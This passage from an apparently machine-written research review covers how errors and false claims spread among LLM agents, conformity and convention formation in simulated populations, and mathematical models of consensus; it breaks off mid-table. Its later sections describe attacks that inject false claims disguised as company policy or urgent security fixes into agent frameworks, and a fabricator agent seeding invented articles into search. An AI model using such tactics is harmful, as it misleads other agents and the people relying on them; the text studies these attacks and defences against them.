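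The trace-level factor cannot be a ratio of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit. If $n$ agents each do one part of a job, each independently gets it wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong part spoils the result, then the team fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This is at most $np$, so the factor is at most $n$. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so their factor of 17.2 is far above the limit of 3.

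The factor's name is also misleading for the independent teams. Their agents never read each other's messages, so one agent's error can reach the final output but cannot mislead another agent. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from several features of a team at once, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own ($p = 0.66$). They conclude that wasted effort explains the differences between teams better than the spread of errors does.

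Their measurements of factual errors agree with the finding that errors shrink. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and the independent teams made 4.6% more. Agents left out information they needed in 8.3% of cases in teams with a lead agent, 24.1% in independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% when working alone.

### Why studies disagree about whether errors grow

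Kim and colleagues and Jamshidi and colleagues report conflicting factors mostly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues' factor, which is above 4, counts extra work, while Jamshidi and colleagues' factor of 0.644 counts doubtful claims. Injected errors cannot explain the conflict, because Kim and colleagues injected none and Jamshidi and colleagues' figure comes from errors that occurred naturally.

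The difference between natural and injected errors matters more for the comparison with Bu and colleagues, whose pipelines lost most of their right answers, because every faulty run in that study began with a serious error. If an early agent makes such an error in only one run in ten, and the pipeline then loses 70% of the problems it would have solved, it loses about 7% of its right answers overall. The average effect of natural errors can therefore be small even when each serious error does great damage. Natural errors may also be harder to catch than an arbitrary wrong number when the later agents run on the same model and are prone to the same mistakes.

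The strongest evidence concerns whether later agents can check what they receive. Bu and colleagues kept the agents and the fault the same and changed only what the agents could see, which cut the loss by more than half in three models. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents were well placed to check, since they had the original prompt and topics that a model can answer from its training. In Zhou and colleagues' sequential teams, a lost handoff left the deciding agent with no other way to get the evidence. Even when every later agent could see the question, the pipelines that the fault had damaged still lost about 30% of their right answers to a single wrong value.

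## Simulated populations of agents

Most of the groups described so far had three to ten agents and a question with a right answer. Researchers also simulate populations of dozens or thousands of agents, often with no right answer, to see where the population settles when nobody is in charge.

### The naming game

In the naming game, software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. A population that ends up using a single name has formed a convention, like a country's choice of which side of the road to drive on.

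Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with 24 agents and a list of ten letters in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt gave each agent a record of its last five meetings, with both players' choices and its own score, but left out that it belonged to a population. The model had to predict a player's next choice, and the software used the prediction as the agent's move. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier.

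Populations of every model converged on a single letter. Three did so within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached a convention, at about the same speed.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the result might only reflect training data, since a model that recognises a coordination game may have learned that such games end in agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognising a coordination game would not explain the result, because the models take it to be a two-player game. They asked each model five times whether it was playing against one person or a population, and every reply was one person. A player who thinks so should keep any name that has worked once, and a population of such players would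 get stuck with different pairs using different names.

The agents' early behaviour supports the reply. With only two letters to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents kept the same name after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. If they always did this, a mismatched pair would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change. The population can converge only because agents also respond to older meetings in their record. Still, a much simpler mathematical version of the game also converges, so agreement is the least surprising of the results.

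### A bias that a test of one agent misses

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, though any letter would have worked equally well. The researchers looked for the cause in games with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no record of earlier meetings chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By their third meeting, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

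The difference comes from how agents respond to a mixed record. An agent that has failed to match twice, and changed its letter in between, chooses M 84.8% of the time if its last partner chose M, but chooses Q only 45.1% of the time if its last partner chose Q. M therefore turns up in more successful meetings, which makes agents still more likely to use it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias and found one in all four models.

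Each agent's own responses to mixed records already favour M on balance, so the bias does not come from the group alone, although the phrase can suggest that it does. Testing an agent with an empty record does not reveal this preference. With two names and a memory of five meetings, an agent's record can take 1,365 forms. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to choose each name given each record, then simulated whole populations from those probabilities without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched games played by the models directly, so a single agent's responses can predict the group's outcome if the test includes its possible histories.

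### What group size changes

Flint and colleagues had agents running on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B play a matching game with eleven pairs of words that have social meanings, such as "her" and "his". In populations of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that agents had at the start and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference, as when Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay" but their populations usually settled on "gay". Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although their agents began with nearly identical preferences. Because the words were only labels in the game, these outcomes are weak evidence of how the models would write about people.

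Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 59.9% with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and practically 100% with a thousand. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance evens out as the group grows, and the model's slight bias toward "African" then determines the result.

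The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five agents would have been misleading about larger groups. A few large Llama populations never settled. Size had the same effect in a version of the game where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, though the cost limited the researchers to testing fewer sizes.

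### Following a visible majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) let each agent see what the rest of the population was doing, which agents in the naming game never see. Half of the population started with one meaningless letter as its "opinion" and half with another. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own current letter. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with anyone and no reward for agreeing.

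After each of 50 agents had chosen a letter about ten times, populations running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus had agreed completely in all 20 runs. Populations running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models' behaviour fitted the same type of S-shaped curve, in which an agent's chance of choosing a letter rises with the share of other agents that hold it. The curves differed mainly in steepness, which the researchers call the majority force.

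For most models this force weakened as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes practically unreachable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The models could count the letters in long lists equally well, so miscounting does not explain why the force weakened. In one simulation that began with 150 Llama agents, any group that failed to agree split in two, until the groups were small enough to reach agreement.

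The effect of population size therefore differed from that in the naming game, where large populations agreed as quickly as small ones. An agent that reads the whole list gets more text with each added member, while one that reads only its last five meetings gets the same amount regardless of population size.

The limit was higher for models that scored better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers base their claim that the best models coordinate "beyond human scale" on a comparison of this limit with Dunbar's number, a limit of about 200 on the relationships a person can maintain. But Dunbar's number describes lasting personal relationships, and nobody has given people the agents' task of reading a list of letters and choosing one.

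### When the majority is against the model's own leaning

The same group later replaced the letters with opinions that a model may already favour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), populations of 50 agents chose between opposing positions from 100 pairs. Most pairs were political, but a few covered topics such as cats versus dogs. The nine models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones.

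Populations of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly every run stayed there. But Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels moved to renewable energy whatever the starting majority, and Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to gender self-identification. The outcome thus depends on whether the model's tendency to follow the majority is stronger than its preference on that subject. De Marzo and colleagues calculate from measurements of both that a population can stay locked in the position it would not otherwise choose for more than 60% of the pairs of positions with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

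They call this lock-in collective misalignment, but they mean only that the population has departed from where it would settle if it started evenly split. In many of the pairs, neither position is a safety failure. The agents give no reasons and are asked only which opinion they "want to support", so they may be treating the list as a hint about the expected reply.

### Committed minorities

Both groups also tested whether a few agents that never change can overturn a settled population. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population in which every agent's record contained a single name, then added agents that always used another. A large enough group of added agents converted everyone else, while a smaller one left a mixture of names.

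The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established name varied greatly with the model and the name. It ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Names that the population tended to choose anyway were harder to overturn and easier to introduce. Llama 3.1 populations dropped their weaker name without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

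The figures for the models are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert. For the other models, the threshold is the share that succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might succeed with more time.

In the opinion experiments, the committed agents joined the population temporarily. When 35 of them joined 50 Gemma agents and supported "biological sex classification" by their presence alone, the population adopted that position and kept it after they left. On energy, the population returned to its earlier position even after exposure to 225 committed agents. The 35 made up 41% of all agents present, so this example does not support the paper's description of such attackers as a small number. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% can be enough on some opinion pairs, where the model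 strongly tends to follow the majority and has little preference of its own.

### A false claim in messages, memory and search results

The agents in these populations exchange a word or an opinion but no evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a smaller but richer simulation. One agent, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim to five honest agents, which were not instructed to believe it. One of the 540 claims used was that a pop group had a member who does not exist.

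In each of ten rounds, an agent searched a simulated web for the claim and saw the top three results. It also read its neighbours' latest messages and its own notes from earlier rounds. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and rewrote its notes. The fabricator published an article supporting the claim every round, and so did any honest agent that had accepted it. The web initially held only real pages, none of which mentioned the invented thing.

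One run with GPT-5.5 concerned a fitness band called the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, an honest agent found the fabricator's article and two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered that it was uncertain because no independent source confirmed the product. By the second round, a neighbour had accepted the claim, and all three search results were articles by agents in the group that went back to the fabricator. The honest agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

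The table gives the percentage of honest agents that accepted a claim when asked alone and after ten rounds in a fully connected group. In the last column, the fabricator always ran on the small Qwen3-8B, and the sample was 100 claims.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator on the same model | Fabricator on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
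| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 17.6 |

Claude Opus 5 agents accepted far fewer claims from the weak fabricator than from another copy of Opus 5. The middle column therefore measures both how well a model writes false articles and how easily it believes them. Changing who could read whose messages made little difference to the final rate for most models.

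Most of the spread came from search. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 84.4% of claims with all three channels, 85.0% with search alone, 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with notes alone. Acceptance was still 83.1% when honest agents never published, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to produce nearly the same result. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that agents believe what they find in a search than that they mislead each other.

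The Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims, which is not bad reasoning when a published article reports an ordinary product launch. But they also accepted 82.4% of the impossible claims, which contradicted a definition, a firm rule or a law of nature. The belief also affected agents' later answers. When asked for three recommendations in the same category, Claude Opus 5 included the invented item in 15.3% of its answers and Qwen3-32B in 75.8%.

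Yu and colleagues then silenced the fabricator after five rounds. Five rounds later, acceptance by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agents had changed by less than one point. The fabricator's articles were still on the web and the agents still had their notes, so the experiment does not show which of the two sustained acceptance. The articles are the more likely cause, because notes had little effect on their own.

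Corrections helped more. Adding one article that refuted the claim after round five lowered acceptance by Qwen3-8B agents from 84.4% to 57.1% by round ten. By then the web could hold up to 30 articles supporting the claim, and a search returned only three, so some agents may never have seen the refutation. When every agent was instead told directly that the claim was false, 27.8% still accepted it five rounds later. No run continued long enough to show whether those agents would eventually reject it too.

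### What the simulations leave out

Every population in the naming game and the opinion experiments consisted of copies of one model. Copies respond to the same record in the same way, so a slight preference adds up across the population, whereas it might cancel out among different models. Since Qwen and GPT-4o populations settled on opposite words, a mixed population could settle on either or fail to agree. Flint and colleagues leave mixed populations, and populations in which agents meet only certain others, to future work.

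The simulated agents also had little or no memory. In the naming game, an agent that has matched five times on a new name has no record of the old one, and the agents in the opinion experiments remembered nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that conventions formed with other memory lengths too. But a deployed agent may keep records for months, and a longer record of the old convention would probably make it harder for a committed minority to replace it.

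Agents in the naming game score points by matching their partners, so their copying is no evidence that they would give up a right answer in a debate. The experiments with lists offered no points, but they gave agents no other information on which to base a choice. De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that the letter experiment had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents share a goal, but agents with conflicting goals or different evidence would have reasons, absent in his experiment, to resist the majority.

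## Mathematical models of agreement and error spread

Simulations show what outcome a group of agents reaches, but often not which property of the agents caused it. A mathematical model derives the outcome from a few stated properties, so a failed prediction points to a wrong assumption. Researchers have built such models for the accuracy of debates, the spread of a false claim through a team, and the conditions under which a group becomes stuck on one answer.

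### Beliefs as counts

In *Debate or Vote*, the proof by Choi and colleagues that debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged represents the agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. In each round the agent draws a set of probabilities for the answers from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about such probabilities, and then picks its answer at random according to them. Averaged over that uncertainty, the chance that it gives answer $k$ is the weight on $k$ divided by the total:

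$$P(y_{i,t} = k) = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha_{i,t}^{(j)}}$$

After each round the agent adds one to the weight of an answer for every peer that gave it. If $c_{i,t}$ lists how many peers gave each answer, then

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same weights. The peer is right with probability 0.6, which raises the agent's own chance to 4/6, and wrong with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is

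$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$$

The peer's answer helps on some questions and hurts on others, and the two effects cancel exactly. More generally, if the agent's weights add up to $W$, its chance of being right is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers that are right with average probability $q$, its expected chance in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Wp + nq}{W + n}$$

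This equals $p$ whenever $q = p$. Mathematicians call a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

The proof covers the average agent, not the group's vote. In the example, a majority vote among five agents that have not yet talked is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent first reads all five answers, including its own, and then answers again, the vote is right 66.7% of the time. Under these assumptions, debate makes the vote slightly worse because agents that read the same answers make mistakes that coincide more often, so a vote corrects fewer of them.

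### Assumptions that keep the average constant

The cancellation requires that an agent's peers be, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Choi and colleagues show that three identical agents in a line may not. If each starts with equal weights on right and wrong and only the first answers correctly, their chances of being right after one round are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent then reads a group whose average chance is 0.38, so its own expected chance falls slightly below 0.40. The condition also fails when a strong model debates weaker ones, so the weaker ones should gain accuracy and the strong one should lose it. If every agent's weights have the same total and everyone reads everyone, the group's average chance of being right still stays constant.

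The assumption that right and wrong answers carry the same weight is more doubtful. If the agent in the example counted a right answer twice, perhaps because it could see that the answer was right, its expected chance would rise to 0.63. If it counted a wrong answer twice, the chance would fall to 0.57. Real agents do not weigh answers equally. In the matched debate experiment, GPT-4o agents with three allies adopted a lone right answer three times as often as a lone wrong one. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes agents that also weigh answers by who gave them, either adopting a peer's view uncritically or clinging to their own earlier answer.

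The weights also change only when peers' answers arrive, so the mathematical model cannot account for agents that become more accurate by reconsidering alone, as the GPT-4o agents did. Average accuracy can also fall, and *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) reports debates in which it declined over the rounds, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

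The equations have another consequence that conflicts with the evidence. For $n$ identical agents that all read each other, the chance that two of them disagree falls by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{n}{(W+n)^2}$$

in the first round, on average. With ten agents, this is a drop of at most a tenth, and later drops are smaller. Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B converged much faster, with the share giving the most common answer rising from 58.4% to 83.5% in two rounds of debate. An agent that merely adds up answers takes on a mixture of its peers' views, whereas the real agents mostly moved to the leading answer. The counting rule can thus give a fair account of average accuracy and a poor one of agreement.

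### Debate and voting in the same tests

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medical examinations. Five copies of one model answered the questions, and each debate ended in a vote. The table shows average accuracy over the seven sets, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
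| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting was more accurate overall than debate for both Qwen and Llama, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from two sets. Voting was right on 99% of arithmetic questions and two rounds of debate on 76%, while on school mathematics voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. On the other five sets, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 126 to 300 questions per set. For Llama, voting was clearly better on most sets. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting differed by about one percentage point or less on most comparisons.

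Whether debate outperforms voting can depend on how the software extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues applied the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate study to school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they instead told the agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect answers that the software failed to read.

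To test whether the average stays constant, the researchers tracked the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds. For Qwen it moved by about a point or less on four of the seven sets, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The first recorded values were 54.0% for arithmetic and 77.4% for school mathematics, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% and 87.1% on the same questions. These first values were therefore most likely measured after the first exchange. If so, accuracy dropped sharply in that exchange and stayed flat only afterwards. Unreadable replies could again account for some of that drop.

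Choi and colleagues ran a more direct check, using debates in which each agent read only some of the others' responses. On the formal logic questions, they reran a single round five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. The six differences they report were at most 2.3 points, which supports the constant average for one round on one subject.

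They also deliberately broke the assumption of equal counting. In five-round debates between Qwen agents, freezing every right answer as soon as an agent gave it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. In one usable version, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in another, they sometimes copied the majority. These versions reached 75.2% and 75.8%, below the 76.9% from a vote with no debate.

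### A false claim that spreads like an infection

Beliefs in the counting model concern a question that every agent answers. *From Spark to Fire* instead follows one false claim through a team and borrows its equation from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the chance that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it. The matrix $A$ records who reads whom, with $a_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ reads agent $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then

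$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr)\left[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - \beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\right]$$

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. Each factor in the second term's product is the chance that one peer fails to pass the claim on. The product is the chance that they all fail, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. The equation treats the peers' attempts as independent and the two rates as fixed.

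When hardly any agent holds the claim, every $s_i$ is small. The factor $1 - s_i(t)$ is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to $\beta$ times the sum of the peers' values. The equation becomes linear:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix eventually stretches or shrinks a vector at a rate set by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For $A$, the size of that eigenvalue is the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, which measures how strongly messages feed back through the group. The early growth factor is therefore $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$, and the claim spreads if this exceeds 1, which means

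$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

In a fully connected group, the radius is the number of peers each agent reads, so six agents have a radius of 5. The researchers fitted a transmission rate of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025 to fully connected groups. The radius times the transmission rate is then $5 \times 0.37 = 1.85$, or 74 times the recovery rate. If one of the six agents starts with the claim, the full equation predicts that on average 47% hold it after one round and 80% after two. The linear approximation gives 133% after two rounds, so it is useful only at the very start.

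### Fitted rates, and the chain that breaks the condition

The researchers estimated the rates from groups of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 runs for each topology. They gave one agent a random codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as infected if the codeword appeared in its output. The table shows three of the four topologies. The radii and the products follow from who reads whom.

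| Topology | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\rho(A)$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Final share infected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98 |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92 |

The growth condition gives the wrong prediction for the one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so every eigenvalue of $A$ is zero. The condition becomes $0 > 0.005$, which is false and implies that the codeword should fade, but 92% of the agents ended up with it. The condition describes growth that sustains itself over many rounds, while a chain needs only one successful pass per link. The full equation does predict spread. If the first agent holds the claim, the expected number of holders rises from 1 to about 1.9 in the first round. For a pipeline, multiplying the chances from link to link, as REPA does with its responses, is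 a better guide than the spectral radius.

The condition also gives little information about groups that do have feedback, because when recovery is almost zero, nearly any loop satisfies it, including two agents that read each other. *From Spark to Fire* acknowledges that the ratio of transmission to recovery becomes unusable in that case, and calls the ratio a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

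The good fit to the codeword data is weak evidence for the equation, because the researchers fitted two rates to four data points per topology. The rate $\beta$ also ranged from 0.37 in the fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain, so it is not a fixed property of an agent, and a value measured in one team can't be reused for another. When the researchers fitted the equation to records of real attacks, the typical error grew from about 3 percentage points to about 17.

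### Six frameworks and a disguised claim

The same paper reports tests of false claims in six frameworks for building agent teams: LangChain and MetaGPT (chains), LangGraph and CrewAI (stars), and AutoGen and CAMEL (fully connected). The researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks every agent adopted it, and in LangChain 89.2% did, although some of the teams included a reviewer. The notice was plausible and was part of the instructions agents are meant to follow, so they may have been obeying it more than failing to detect an error.

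In the star teams, the spread of an error depended greatly on where it started. When it started with the central agent, all agents adopted it in both frameworks. When it started with an outer agent, 15.9% of agents adopted it in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This agrees with the equation, in which the central agent must adopt a claim before it can reach the other agents.

In a more realistic attack, the researchers inserted one false message while the agents were working, and its wording mattered as much as its position. When worded plainly, the claim spoiled the final result in almost no runs, apart from 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems and a few smaller exceptions. When presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it spoiled 76.7% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 31.7% to 51.7% in CrewAI. LangGraph failed almost every time despite having the same star layout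 as CrewAI, so a team's layout does not determine how far a claim spreads.

The paper also reports that more error had accumulated before later corrections, with 1.0 polluted round when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This figure counts the wrong material written before the correction, so it is bound to grow with time and does not show that agents became harder to correct.

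### Tracking claims between agents

The researchers also built software that sits between the agents and is intended to lower the transmission rate. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. It passes on supported claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender for rewriting. Its handling of uncertain claims depends on the setting. Speed forwards them with a warning, Balanced checks those from central agents, and Strict checks all of them against outside evidence.

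The paper's headline result is that this defence prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs, which is the average for Speed, the weakest setting, over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. Balanced averaged 93% and Strict 94%. That 89% includes the plain attack, which usually failed even without a defence. For the two disguised attacks alone, Speed averaged 86%. Its worst result was 58.3%, for LangGraph against the policy disguise, and no setting exceeded 76.7% for LangGraph against the security disguise. Strict used about 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed for each usable result.

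Refitting the equation with the layer in place further tests the growth condition. In LangGraph, the fitted transmission rate fell from 0.42 to 0.07 under Speed, and the final share of infected agents fell from 80% to 18%. In AutoGen, the rate fell from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share from 76% to 17%. The condition still predicted spread in both, because $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$. The layer contained the claim by slowing its spread enough for the work to finish first. For a team that works for only a few rounds, the size of the difference between $\beta\rho(A)$ and $\delta$ matters more than which is larger.

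### When a group locks in

An infection needs only one carrier, but agents that choose between two answers often respond to which side is ahead. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with equations that physicists devised for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Agents choose between two answers, $+1$ and $-1$, and $m(t)$ is the average of their choices in round $t$. An even split gives 0 and full agreement gives $+1$ or $-1$. The average then changes as follows:

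$$m(t+1) = \tanh\left[\frac{\lambda\,z\,m(t) + h}{T}\right] + \eta(t)$$

The conformity $\lambda$ is how strongly one peer influences an agent, $z$ is the number of peers each agent sees, and $h$ is the agents' own leaning toward one answer. $T$ is the sampling temperature, and higher values make a language model's choice of words more random. The term $\eta$ is chance variation, which shrinks as the group grows. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that stays between $-1$ and $+1$.

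Near zero, $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$. With no leaning and no chance variation, each round therefore multiplies a small lead by $\lambda z / T$. The lead grows, and the group locks in, if

$$\frac{\lambda z}{T} > 1$$

Suppose eleven agents all see each other and are split six to five, with a conformity of 0.1 per peer, so that $\lambda z = 1$. At a temperature of 0.5, the lead at first nearly doubles each round, and after five rounds about 97% of choices fall on the leading side. At a temperature of 2, the lead halves each round and disappears. In the counting model, a lead of six to five stays the same on average. The S-shaped response allows a group to reach near-unanimity, and De Marzo and colleagues measured curves of this kind in most of their populations.

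A leaning $h$ determines which side wins, and at a low temperature even a slight leaning is enough. In a group of eleven agents, the random swing in one round can be about 0.3, which is larger than a lead of one vote. Okawa therefore expects small groups to change gradually as conformity rises, and only very large populations to change sharply.

### Diversity in the same equation

If the agents differ, the group's response is the average of their separate curves. For example, if every agent has $\lambda z/T = 2$, the group settles with about 98% of choices on one side. If half the agents have 0.4 instead, it settles at about 72%, because the less conforming half often chooses the other answer. Agents that lean in opposite directions weaken the consensus further.

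Okawa tested this on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three. The agents chose between two options with no right answer, and Okawa pushed them toward one option by adjusting the probability of its word. The average final choice ranged from $-0.7$ to 0.5 in single-model groups and from $-0.5$ to 0.2 in mixed groups. Okawa estimated each model's conformity and leaning from the single-model groups alone, and the equation then closely predicted the results for the mixed groups. This is a better test than the fit to the codeword data, because Okawa didn't use the mixed groups to make the estimates.

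The theory explains another test of diversity less well. Okawa mixed agents with slightly different temperatures, such as 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and reports less bias and better performance on investment advice and on judging other models' answers. But the threshold depends on the average of $1/T$, which is 0.669 for this mixture and 0.667 for a uniform group at 1.5. The equation predicts almost no difference, so something else, perhaps chance, produced the improvement. Okawa also measured investment performance over only five weeks of market returns.

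### Evidence on randomness and conformity

Low temperatures produced more one-sided groups. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built investment portfolios over seven rounds. At a temperature of 0.1 they settled within one or two rounds on portfolios weighted toward American assets, and this happened much less at 0.8 and above. Six GPT-3.5 agents judging pairs of answers favoured the answers GPT-3.5 had written, mostly at low temperatures, where they also agreed less often with human judges. In a simpler task, eleven agents chose between two symbols, or assigned a job to Jane or John, and groups running on several models agreed more as the temperature fell.

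A low temperature can make copies of a model agree without any influence between them. If $\lambda = 0$, $h = 0.2$ and $T = 0.1$, the equation gives $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, so 98% of choices fall on one side although no agent has read another's answer. This matters particularly for the GPT models in Okawa's study, whose estimated conformity in the Jane and John task was negative, meaning that on average they moved slightly away from their peers. A group with negative conformity cannot pass the threshold, so under the equation, any near-unanimity in it must come from a shared leaning. Conformity is a plausible cause for Llama, DeepSeek and one version of Qwen, which had positive values. A control in which agents answer again alone at the same temperature would distinguish conformity from a shared leaning.

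The equation also assumes that each extra peer adds the same influence, so larger groups should lock in more easily. Evidence from some models contradicts this. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that raising the number of invented participants from five to ten hardly changed their influence, and De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority's influence weakened as the list of agents grew. The equation also treats each model's conformity as fixed, which is doubtful. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that in groups of different models, one model defers to another only under specific conditions. An estimate of $\lambda$ from two neutral symbols may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves in a debate about medicine.

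Raising the temperature helps only when the agents' shared leaning is wrong. Okawa's full equation splits the leaning into a part that favours the correct answer and a part that comes from bias, and noise weakens both. In the symbol and name tasks, no answer was correct, so every consensus counted as bias. On a question that most agents would answer correctly alone, the same noise would break up a correct consensus.

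## Game experiments with and without messages

Researchers test whether cheap talk changes how agents play a game by running the game with and without a message channel and comparing the cooperation rates (the share of moves that are cooperative). Most of this work uses three games.

### The three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's points first:

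| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
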